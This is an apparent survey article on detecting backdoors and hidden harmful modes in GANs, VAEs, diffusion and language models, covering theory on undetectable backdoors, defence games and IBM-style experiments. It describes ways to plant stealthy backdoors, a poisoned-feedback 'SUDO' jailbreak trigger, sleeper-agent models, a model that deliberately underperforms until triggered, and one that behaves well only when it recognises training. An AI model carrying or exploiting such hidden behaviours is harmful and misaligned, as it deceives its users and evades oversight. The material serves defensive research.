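# Finding hidden harmful behaviour in generative models by sampling, gradient search and inspection of weights

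## What a harmful mode is and what an inspector has to work with

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sounds or texts resembling its training examples. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the model will do with every possible input. A model can therefore behave acceptably on almost everything its users try and still produce harmful output for a small set of inputs. Such a set is called a harmful mode. A harmful mode that somebody planted on purpose is a backdoor. The input that activates a backdoor is its trigger, and the resulting output is its target. Inspectors look for harmful modes in finished models, usually ones that other people trained.

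### How a generator turns an input into an output

We use "generator" for any trained model of this sort. Generators start from different kinds of input, which matters for detection because a trigger has to be somewhere in the input.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network called the generator transforms a latent vector into an image, layer by layer. The latent vector is a list of random numbers, often a hundred or more, each drawn from a normal distribution. During training, a second network, the discriminator, classifies images as real or generated, and the generator improves until the discriminator fails. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also learns to map latent vectors to images. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) describes an autoencoder as an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. A VAE arranges its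 latent vectors so that a random one also decodes to a plausible image, which lets the decoder serve as a generator by itself. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors.

*TooBad* (2026) gives the standard account of diffusion models, in which a forward process adds Gaussian noise to a training image in many steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the user starts from pure noise and the network removes some of it at each step. Text-to-image versions also take a prompt, which steers the denoising. *BadBlocks* (2025) mentions attacks that place the trigger in the starting noise, the prompt, or the style of a picture that the user supplies for editing.

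A language model takes a prompt as input rather than a latent vector. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A mechanism called attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one.

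### Four distributions and two aims

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, supplied a definition precise enough to work with. It uses four probability distributions. Ordinary inputs follow $P_{\text{sample}}$, and normal data, the kind of output the model is supposed to give, follow $P_{\text{data}}$. The planter adds a distribution of trigger inputs, $P_{\text{trigger}}$, and one of target outputs, $P_{\text{target}}$, and then wants a generator $G^*$ that satisfies two conditions:

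$$G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \ \text{ for } Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}$$

$$G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \ \text{ for } Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$$

The upper line is target fidelity, which means that triggers produce the target. The lower line is stealth, which means that ordinary inputs produce normal data, so a user who runs the model in the usual way notices nothing.

The running example is a generator that turns a latent vector of 100 random numbers into a small picture of a handwritten digit. The tampered version does the same, except that for one particular latent vector it returns an icon of a devil's face. $P_{\text{trigger}}$ and $P_{\text{target}}$ are therefore each concentrated on a single point.

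The text example comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Developers commonly make chat models safe by having people compare pairs of answers, training a reward model to imitate those judgements, and training the chat model to score well with the reward model. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The finished chat model stays safe without the word, but adding it to any prompt switches off the refusals.

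| | Digit generator | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | random latent vectors | prompts without the trigger word |
| Normal data | handwritten digits | helpful answers, and refusals of harmful requests |
| Trigger inputs | one chosen latent vector | any prompt with "SUDO" added |
| Target outputs | one picture of a devil's face | compliant answers to harmful requests |

The chat experiment also shows roughly how far the two aims conflict. When the annotator corrupted 0.5% of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers fell from 75% to 44% on examples with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean examples held up even with 10% of the data corrupted, so a conventional evaluation would have found nothing wrong. To carry the backdoor through to the chat model itself, the annotator had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons, for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

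Triggers vary more than these two examples suggest. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered over a conversation, and other work in which it is the act of fine-tuning the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model whose answers slant only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Another of their models reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to the topic alone. When the trigger is a fixed phrase, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions often work too, and that in some models a single token of the phrase is enough. This helps an inspector, who may be able to set off the behaviour without finding the exact phrase.

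Targets vary as much. A picture of a devil among digits is easy to recognise once it appears, because $P_{\text{target}}$ and $P_{\text{data}}$ do not overlap. Salem and colleagues built digit generators in which the two do overlap. Setting the last number of the latent vector to −100 restricts the output to the digits 0 to 4. Each picture is a normal digit, so only a count over many pictures would show the change. Rawat and colleagues give a more worrying case of overlap, a generator of anonymised records that returns real personal data when triggered.

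Image generators differ most from language models in whether the distribution of ordinary inputs is known. For a GAN, $P_{\text{sample}}$ is a known formula, and an inspector can draw from it as often as the budget allows. The inspector can therefore define a detection probability, the chance that one ordinary random input gives output outside the range of normal data. Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that people will type into a language model, so a tester has to collect prompts and hope that they resemble real use.

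Some harmful modes also fit the definition poorly. Haselhorst and colleagues include a model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random until its trigger appears, and then answers them competently. Its ordinary behaviour is the deceptive part, and the trigger restores its real ability.

### Planted and accidental modes

Some harmful modes arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, calls these "natural" trojans, as distinct from injected ones, and says the programme found them in models. A model may pick up a shortcut from untampered training data, such as an association between cows and grass. In a language model, an innocent phrase can come to trigger biased or toxic answers. Haselhorst and colleagues name training with imperfect rewards as another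 source of harmful modes. For example, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may do so only in circumstances that nobody thought to test.

Whether a harmful mode is deliberate or accidental matters for blame but much less for search, because an inspector sees only weights and outputs, and neither records an intention. Reese and colleagues report that this caused false alarms throughout the programme, since a network that consistently gets one category of input wrong may contain a trojan or may simply be a poor network. Nobody has worked to conceal an accidental mode, which helps the inspector. But nobody has chosen a neat target for it either, so the inspector may not recognise the harm on seeing it.

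A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output it was trained to refuse, whether or not anybody planted anything. Rando and Tramèr distinguish ordinary jailbreaks, which an attacker has to search for, from backdoors, where the person who planted one already has a word that works with every prompt. An inspector who finds an odd string that stops a model from refusing cannot tell from that alone whether it is an ordinary jailbreak or a backdoor.

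### Why people run models they did not train

Training a large generator takes data, hardware and skill that most organisations lack. To explain why users download trained models from public collections, Rawat and colleagues cite StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic images of faces and reportedly needed more than 41 days of training on a high-end graphics processor. Language models can pass through more parties before reaching the user, who may receive a third party's fine-tune of a company's model or a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank update to the weights distributed as a separate file. Any of these parties can alter the weights, sometimes with little effort. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes EvilEdit, an attack on text-to-image models that changes only a small number of parameters and requires no training or data.

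Training in-house reduces the exposure but doesn't end it, because large training sets come from the open web. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration from a security conference, which showed that web domains hosting parts of public datasets sometimes expire and that whoever buys such a domain can change what later downloads contain.

Ordinary security software does not cover harmful behaviour that a model has learned. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the code that accompanies a model, which is traditional malware for existing scanners to catch, from poisoning of the weights, where the model itself has learned the malicious behaviour.

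Someone who plants a harmful mode in a generator can do damage without ever entering the trigger. Rawat and colleagues consider attackers with different degrees of control over the deployed generator's inputs. An attacker with access to the inputs can produce the target output at will. One who only knows or guesses the random seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" draws, can choose as the trigger a latent vector that the victim's own program will draw, and can improve the odds by publishing sample code with the seed already set. An attacker with no control may only need to reveal that the generator can produce the target. In that case, they expect a compliance officer to shut the model down and order a review of everything made with it.

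How often any of this happens outside laboratories is much less certain. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack. Because the detectors are imperfect, this is weak evidence that such attacks are absent, but it does mean that researchers have mostly measured detection on backdoors they planted themselves.

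### What the inspector may know

What an inspector can do depends most on whether they have access to the weights. With white-box access, they can see the weights and every internal computation, while through a provider's interface they can only send inputs and look at outputs. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it does not work on models available only through an interface. Rawat and colleagues consider only white-box inspectors, arguing that an attacker can otherwise mount a simple attack that is practically impossible to detect.

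An inspector can learn what normal output looks like from all or part of the training data, but people who download a model usually have none. A reference model, meaning one of the same kind that the inspector trusts to be clean, can partly make up for this. Haselhorst and colleagues use a public model as the reference, along with about ten thousand ordinary, unlabelled prompts. Their assumption that the public model is clean is important because a comparison cannot reveal a behaviour that both models share.

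An inspector often knows something about the target. The owner of a generator that draws cartoon dinosaurs for children, for example, can list many things that must never appear and search for those, but the search does not cover targets nobody thought of. Rawat and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the trigger, since an inspector who knew it could try it. They also assume that the defender cannot train a replacement from scratch, since a defender who could would have had no reason to download the model.

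Published methods differ widely in what they assume an inspector has. Haselhorst and colleagues object that earlier defences require the poisoned training set, labelled examples of the bad behaviour, or knowledge of the trigger's form, which an auditor with a finished model is unlikely to have. A high detection score means little without knowing which of these the method was allowed to use.

### Four kinds of inspection and three questions

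The most direct way to inspect a model is to generate many samples from ordinary inputs and test whether any of them, or the collection as a whole, departs from normal data. In gradient search, the inspector computes how a small change in the input would alter the output, then adjusts the input step by step towards a suspicious result. A search that aims to reconstruct an unknown trigger is called trigger inversion, whatever method it uses. Static inspection examines the architecture and weights for traces of tampering without running the model. Dynamic inspection runs the model and examines activations, gradients or other internal quantities, for instance to find units that stay inactive on all ordinary inputs.

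Researchers first developed many of these ideas for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. One early defence, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a possible trigger for each category and compares the results. A generator has no such list. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) adds that the older methods do not transfer directly to diffusion models because generation takes many steps, the latent space is very large, and a text prompt also affects the output.

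Inspectors also try to answer different questions about a model, and answering one does not always answer the others. Someone deciding whether to install a model needs to know whether it is compromised. If it is, that may be enough reason to reject it, even if nobody ever learns what the backdoor does. Other inspectors want to find the trigger itself. A working trigger shows that the model is compromised, and the inspector can check it by measuring its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which it produces the target behaviour. If the search fails, the model may still be compromised, because the trigger may be of a form that the search did not cover.

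The question *Is the mode firing now?* concerns a model already in use, and an inspector can answer it without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems. The evidence comes from "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a simple linear classifier on such a model's internal activations can pick out the inputs likely to set it off, even when the examples used to fit the classifier contain neither the cue nor the harmful behaviour. An operator could use such a classifier to block the answer without knowing which part of the prompt was responsible.

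## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Rawat and colleagues state two propositions on the limits of how well a generator can combine target fidelity with stealth. Both rely on the support of a distribution, roughly the set of values it can produce. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every region around it, however small, has positive probability. For the normally distributed latent vectors of a GAN, the support is the entire latent space.

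### Why a continuous generator cannot be perfectly stealthy

If the target outputs and the normal outputs do not overlap, as with the devil's face among handwritten digits, perfect stealth requires the trigger inputs to have probability zero under $P_{\text{sample}}$. If a randomly sampled input were a trigger with probability $p > 0$, the model would produce the devil's face with probability $p$, and its outputs could not follow $P_{\text{data}}$, which contains no devils.

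An event with probability zero can still happen. Every single latent vector has probability zero under a normal distribution, yet each draw produces one of them, which makes the seed-guessing attack possible. A trigger set of probability zero can also be infinite. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues used as triggers all vectors of 100 numbers whose first 50 are exactly zero. An ordinary draw has probability zero of matching that pattern, but there are enough such vectors to make a digit generator produce a whole distribution of clothing pictures. A generator returns one output per latent vector, so the planter needs at least as many triggers as targets.

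The other proposition concerns the inputs near a trigger. It assumes that

- the triggers lie within the support of $P_{\text{sample}}$,
- every trigger produces a target,
- every target lies at a distance of at least $\epsilon > 0$ from every normal output, and
- the generator $G^*$ is continuous, so that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes.

Under these assumptions the detection probability is greater than zero. The proof is short. Take any trigger $z^*$. Because $G^*$ is continuous, there is a radius $\delta > 0$ such that

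$$\|z - z^*\| < \delta \quad \Rightarrow \quad \|G^*(z) - G^*(z^*)\| < \epsilon.$$

For every such $z$ the output has moved less than $\epsilon$ away from a target, which is too little to reach any normal output. The whole ball of radius $\delta$ around the trigger therefore gives abnormal output. Since $z^*$ lies in the support of $P_{\text{sample}}$, that ball has positive probability, and

$$\text{detection probability} \ \geq \ \Pr(\|Z - z^*\| < \delta) \ > \ 0.$$

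A continuous generator that meets the other assumptions cannot be perfectly stealthy, because perfect stealth requires a detection probability of exactly zero. Standard neural networks are continuous, so a tampered digit generator of the usual kind must produce devils, or something between a devil and a digit, for some inputs other than the trigger.

The planter can get around this by breaking one of the assumptions. Rawat and colleagues describe a generator that checks each input and passes any trigger to a second network. The switch is discontinuous and the detection probability is zero, so only an inspector with white-box access can find it. A supplier may also prescribe an unusual sampling distribution, such as a mixture of very many Gaussians, which Rawat and colleagues treat as a warning sign because it may leave holes for a trigger. And if the targets overlap with normal data, as in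 the generator that returns only the digits 0 to 4, there is no gap $\epsilon$.

### How small the abnormal region can be

A detection probability greater than zero is a weak guarantee. Rawat and colleagues give an example that favours the inspector. All components of the trigger are positive, and the target has spilled over so far that every latent vector with only positive components gives abnormal output. This region, the positive orthant, is unbounded. But each component of a random vector is positive with probability one half, independently of the others, so a vector of $d$ components lands in the orthant with probability $2^{-d}$. For $d = 128$, a common size, that is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. An inspector who checked a million outputs per second would need about $10^{25}$ years on average to find the first abnormal one.

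A competent planter will spoil much less than an orthant. Consider the digit generator again, with its latent vectors of 100 numbers, and suppose that abnormal output fills a ball of radius 1 around the trigger. The squares of 100 standard normal numbers add up to about 100, so a typical trigger lies at a distance of about 10 from the origin. Multiplying the probability density at such a point by the volume of the ball gives

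$$\Pr(\|Z - z^*\| < 1) \approx \frac{e^{-50}}{(2\pi)^{50}} \cdot \frac{\pi^{50}}{50!} = \frac{1}{2^{50}\, e^{50}\, 50!} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-102},$$

or roughly $10^{-101}$. The density varies across the ball, but allowing for this hardly changes the result.

In 100 dimensions, two random vectors typically lie about 14 apart, so a draw will almost never land within 1 of a point chosen beforehand at distance 10 from the origin. Even a ball of radius 5 around that point has a probability of only about $10^{-32}$. The probability rises to roughly one in two million only when the radius reaches about 10 and the ball extends to the origin.

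What sets the radius is how steeply the output changes around the trigger. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|G^*(z) - G^*(z')\| \leq L \, \|z - z'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. With this bound, the proof above works for $\delta = \epsilon / L$. If the gap between targets and normal outputs is 10 and $L$ is also 10, the guaranteed radius is 1 and the guaranteed detection probability is the $10^{-101}$ just calculated. Doubling the steepness halves the radius, which in 100 dimensions divides the volume of the ball by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The planter therefore has a strong reason to train a generator that switches abruptly between digit and devil. Rawat and colleagues found such rapid transitions around their triggers, and in most of their experiments a million samples contained nothing that resembled the target.

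The planter can also move the trigger to where random inputs hardly ever fall. Rawat and colleagues tried a vector with all 100 components equal to 100. It lies 1,000 units from the origin, and the density there is lower than at the origin by a factor of about $10^{217{,}000}$. They note, however, that such an extreme trigger may leave unusual weights in the first layers, which could expose it to someone inspecting the weights.

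These figures are lower bounds on the detection probability. A carelessly made backdoor may affect a much larger region than it needs to, in which case sampling can detect it. A run of clean samples can also put an upper limit on how common abnormal output is, but no feasible number of samples can bring that limit close to $10^{-101}$.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any feasible method, including methods more sophisticated than drawing inputs at random. They studied classifiers, and regression models that return a number between −1 and 1. Whoever plants the backdoor holds a secret key and can use it to change the model's answer by slightly altering any input.

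The definition of "undetectable" compares two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. An inspector receives a model from one of them and has to decide which. The backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time inspector does essentially no better than guessing. Polynomial time, the standard formal substitute for "feasible", means that the amount of computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has different versions depending on what the inspector may see.

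The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of cryptography already rests on this assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient inspector who sees only outputs can tell from the original. Such an inspector cannot find even one input on which the tampered and clean models differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not enable anyone without the key to make new ones.

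Access to the weights helps only partly. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, someone who reads the description of such a model may be able to see that it contains a backdoor, but still has no efficient way to find an input that sets it off. Trigger inversion must therefore fail on this model, however good the search algorithm is, unless the cryptographic assumption is false.

The white-box theorem rules out stronger detectors but is much narrower in scope. It covers random Fourier features, a training method that draws the first layer of a network at random, applies a cosine, and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, this method has a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The result holds when the planter must use the prescribed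 algorithm and data and controls only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption. Anyone who sees one triggered input for the Fourier-feature backdoor can trigger the model on any other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. In practice, developers start from random weights and adjust all the layers over many rounds of training. The paper leaves open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that process. The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but they don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that planting a backdoor by corrupting the training data would probably leave detectable traces.

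Training a model a little further may not remove a backdoor that the user cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone planting a backdoor can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and whose weights do not change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. However, an inspector who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that its weights did not change, which would be strange for an ordinary network.

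### When a defence is possible

These impossibility results all concern an inspector who has a model but no particular input to examine. For this reason, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers the hidden behaviour.

They define it as a game over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

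1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

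The defender sees the full description of the function. The attacker must choose $f$ before learning the trigger $x^*$. An attacker who knew the trigger first could make the original function behave oddly at $x^*$ and the "backdoored" one behave normally there, which would leave the defender no basis for detecting the backdoor.

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "1 above some threshold, 0 below it" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable probability of winning is

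$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \cdot \varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore be nearly certain when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and can do little better than guess when it is much larger.

Rarity makes a harmful mode hard to find by sampling, but this defence relies on it. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, there is at least a four in five chance that none of these answers is affected. A learning algorithm then uses them to predict the answer for the input under examination. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. With enough votes, the error is at most about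 $15 \cdot \text{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \cdot \varepsilon$. For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%.

The prediction algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, but any efficient learning algorithm for the class can replace it and make the defence efficient. Christiano and colleagues also give a negative result for general programs. They assume one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance against the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when given the full description and the trigger itself.

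A defender can succeed without learning anything for some classes between these extremes, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf holding the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, so in a tree of moderate size it rarely ends up very deep. A backdoor that affects few inputs needs a deep leaf in either the original or the tampered tree, and because the trigger was random, that leaf is probably in the tampered one. The defender can therefore run the tree they are given once and reject the input if the leaf is too deep. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computed the answer and ignores its behaviour on other inputs.

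That is encouraging for anyone who wants to catch a trigger by watching a model run, but it doesn't generalise easily. Christiano and colleagues report a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simple one on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor looking for rare patterns at single gates would miss that input. An equivalent way of writing the same formula does contain a part that almost never switches on, so whether the trigger is visible depends on how the planter wrote the function.

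Harmful modes that arise by accident fit this game less well, because nobody chose their triggers at random. Christiano and colleagues discuss a model that learns to cooperate when it recognises signs of training and to misbehave otherwise. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying in this case, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour and may produce it again. Mechanistic defences don't have this problem, but few examples exist.

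Another response is to make the backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without the need to see them. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but errs on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three computations has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost always right. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular pair would gain nothing, because the user never enters that pair directly.

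The same idea removes backdoors from some machine learning models, using only their outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build an entire clean model when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. These functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. When the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, they can compute a safe answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation. The only assumptions the user cannot check are about the true labels, which the attacker does not control.

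The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors also analysed an older remedy, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it by corrupting the model's answers across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The 2024 method avoids this weakness by querying the model across the entire input distribution.

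### From classifiers to generators

Only the two propositions about stealth were written for generators, and even they do not cover every kind. The spillover argument applies only when inputs can lie arbitrarily close to a trigger. Latent vectors can, but prompts consist of discrete tokens, so continuity does not limit how differently a language model may treat two prompts that differ by one token. Microsoft observed that partial triggers often work, but this reflects how training tends to shape language models, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for a new model.

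The outputs-only theorem is proved for classifiers and regression models, but it should carry over in substance to generative models. The proof relies on the tampered and clean models agreeing on every input that an inspector can feasibly find, which does not require the output to be a label. The switching generator of Rawat and colleagues shows the same limit more simply, because an inspector who never submits a trigger sees exactly what the clean generator would have returned. The white-box theorem gives less reason for pessimism, because it covers only particular networks with one hidden layer, and its proof does not extend to a GAN, a diffusion model or a large language model trained in the ordinary way.

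Impossibility results for classifiers carry over to language models more readily than defences do. A language model can act as a classifier by answering a yes-or-no question, and a class of models that contains a hard case is at least as hard as that case. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare methods of finding backdoors in fine-tuned language models. Because of such results, they accept that no detector can be complete and ask how detectors compare on a given class of backdoors.

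The positive results need more work before they apply to generators. Christiano and colleagues point out that their game extends to functions whose outputs are real numbers, or anything else with a defined distance between outputs, which would include images. In that version, the backdoored function must stay close to the original on average and differ from it by at least 1 at the trigger. However, their theorems cover only functions that output 0 or 1. Adapting the voting defence to generators would require training a new generator on the suspect model's ordinary outputs and comparing the two on the input in question. Typical users download a finished model to avoid that kind of work.

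Generative models pose a more basic obstacle to removal without detection, which relies on working out the right answer to one question from the right answers to other, random questions, as can be done with sums. A random latent vector has no single right answer, because any good picture of a digit will do, and averaging the pictures for many different vectors gives a blur. A request for a poem also has many acceptable answers, none of which follows from the answers to other prompts.

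## A controlled comparison on image and audio generators

Theoretical results don't settle how well inspection works against backdoors that people actually build. Rawat and colleagues at IBM published the first study of this question for generators in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They planted backdoors in several generators by different methods, then compared the results of inspecting the tampered models and clean ones. Salem and colleagues had already planted backdoors in autoencoders and GANs in 2020, using a method called BAAAN, but they tested no defences.

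### How the planted models differ

The crudest method adds pictures of the target to the training data. The generator should reproduce the proportions in that data, so if one training picture in ten shows a devil, about one output in ten will too. Rawat and colleagues needed at least one in ten before the trigger worked reasonably well, and training became unstable. This model is easy to detect, since twenty random outputs have about an 88% chance of including at least one devil.

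A computation bypass, in which a switch in the generator passes triggers to a second network, has the opposite weakness. Sampling can never expose it, but the switch and second network are easy to see in the computation graph (the list of operations the model performs) because standard generators do not branch this way.

The more serious methods train a network for target fidelity and stealth together. The planter can train the network from scratch, which requires the full training data. The other two methods need only a copy of a finished clean generator and no training data. The planter can retrain the generator, changing its weights but not its architecture, so that it produces the target for the trigger and its old pictures for everything else. Or the planter can extend the generator by freezing its weights, adding units to some layers and training only the additions.

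BAAAN also trains from scratch, but with two discriminators. One compares ordinary outputs with normal data, and the other compares triggered outputs with examples of the target. Salem and colleagues measured the damage to ordinary output with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. The backdoor raised the FID by 0.8% for handwritten digits and lowered it slightly for two other image collections. Even when the trigger made a generator of colour photographs produce handwritten digits, its FID on ordinary inputs rose by only 1.6%. Separate training runs of a clean model can easily differ by that much, so an inspector can't detect the backdoor from a quality score.

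### What each inspection looks for

Rawat and colleagues define static inspection as a search for four signs. Parallel paths in the computation graph suggest a bypass. Large blocks of zeros in a weight matrix suggest that somebody has joined two networks that do not exchange signals. Unusually large biases, the constants a layer adds to its sums, can keep a unit switched off for ordinary inputs. Excess capacity, meaning more parameters than the task seems to need, leaves room for a second behaviour.

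The zeros come directly from the way the extended model works. In the middle of the extended part, the weight matrix of a layer has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix},$$

where $W$ holds the original weights and $W^*$ the added ones. The zeros prevent the added units from disturbing the original computation. If the planter doubles the size of the layer, half of the entries in its matrix are zero.

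Dynamic inspection covers three signs. Some units may stay inactive on all ordinary inputs, which suggests that they are used only for the trigger. The gradients may be too small or too erratic to guide a search. The output may also change abruptly when the input changes slightly, as it does at the edge of the region around a trigger. Random inputs almost never come close enough to a trigger to reveal this sensitivity.

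The remaining two inspections examine outputs. Brute-force sampling generates far more outputs than anyone could look at, so the inspector needs a rule for choosing the suspicious ones. If the inspector knows possible targets, they can pick the outputs closest to them. If they have the training data, they can pick the outputs farthest from any training example. If they have neither, they can group the outputs into clusters and examine those far from every cluster centre.

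In the gradient search that Rawat and colleagues tested, the inspector has a picture $x_{\text{target}}$ of the suspected target and looks for

$$\min_z \|G^*(z) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2,$$

the smallest squared distance between the target and anything the generator can produce. They ran the search from five random latent vectors. Without a known target, they suggest comparing outputs with average training samples or with random outputs of the generator, to find inputs that give something anomalous.

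### Results on small networks

For the main experiment they used DCGANs, a standard type of GAN for small images. One generated handwritten digits in the style of MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale 28 by 28 pixel pictures. Another generated colour pictures in the style of CIFAR10, which contains 60,000 small photographs of objects in ten categories. They also tampered with a VAE for digits, which had about 195,000 parameters, compared with more than 2.3 million for the DCGANs. Each model took a latent vector of 100 random numbers as input.

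The target was always the devil icon, chosen because none of these models could easily produce it by accident. The team repeated each attack with five triggers drawn at random from the ordinary distribution. The figures are averages over the five triggers, except for gradient search, where the team kept the worst result, assuming that whoever planted the behaviour would choose the trigger that is hardest to find. The last three columns give squared distances from the target.

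| Generator | Version | FID | Output at the trigger | Nearest of a million samples | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST DCGAN | clean | 7.7 | – | 1,820.4 | 820.6 |
| | from scratch | 7.9 | 0.156 | 882.0 | 0.098 |
| | retrained | 7.0 | 0.008 | 1,814.1 | 0.0021 |
| | extended | 7.0 | 0.407 | 1,814.1 | 815.5 |
| MNIST VAE | clean | 35.8 | – | 1,756.9 | 961.1 |
| | from scratch | 36.4 | 1.996 | 1,792.2 | 0.373 |
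| | retrained | 36.5 | 0.042 | 1,760.0 | 0.027 |
| | extended | 35.8 | 0.509 | 1,756.9 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR10 DCGAN | clean | 51.4 | – | 1,078.2 | 263.2 |
| | from scratch | 53.6 | 2.261 | 857.1 | 0.511 |
| | retrained | 51.5 | 0.003 | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| | extended | 51.6 | 0.003 | 1,078.2 | 362.5 |

Every trigger reproduced the devil almost perfectly, with little or no loss of quality in ordinary outputs. On MNIST, the retrained and extended DCGANs had slightly better FIDs than the clean DCGAN.

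Sampling failed to reveal the target image. Among a million outputs of the retrained MNIST model, the nearest to the target devil was at a distance of 1,814, against 1,820 for the clean model. Both distances average about 2.3 per pixel over 784 pixels, which is far too much for the pictures to look alike. The DCGANs trained from scratch did show slight traces of the target, and on MNIST their nearest sample was half as far from it as the clean model's. Even that sample did not resemble a devil, and noticing that it was closer would have required both the target picture and a clean model.

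Gradient search succeeded on every model that the planter had trained from scratch or retrained. On the retrained MNIST model it came within 0.0021 of the target, while on the clean model it never got closer than 820.6. The planter's own trigger gave a larger average distance of 0.008, so the search does not need to recover the trigger itself. Any input with the same effect is enough to show that the generator can produce a devil.

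The same search did not find the devil on the extended DCGANs, although both models had inputs that produced it almost exactly. For MNIST it stopped at a distance of 815.5, which an inspector could not distinguish from the clean model's result. For CIFAR10 it stopped at 362.5, farther from the devil than the search on the clean model. On the extended VAE, however, gradient search came within 0.024 of the devil.

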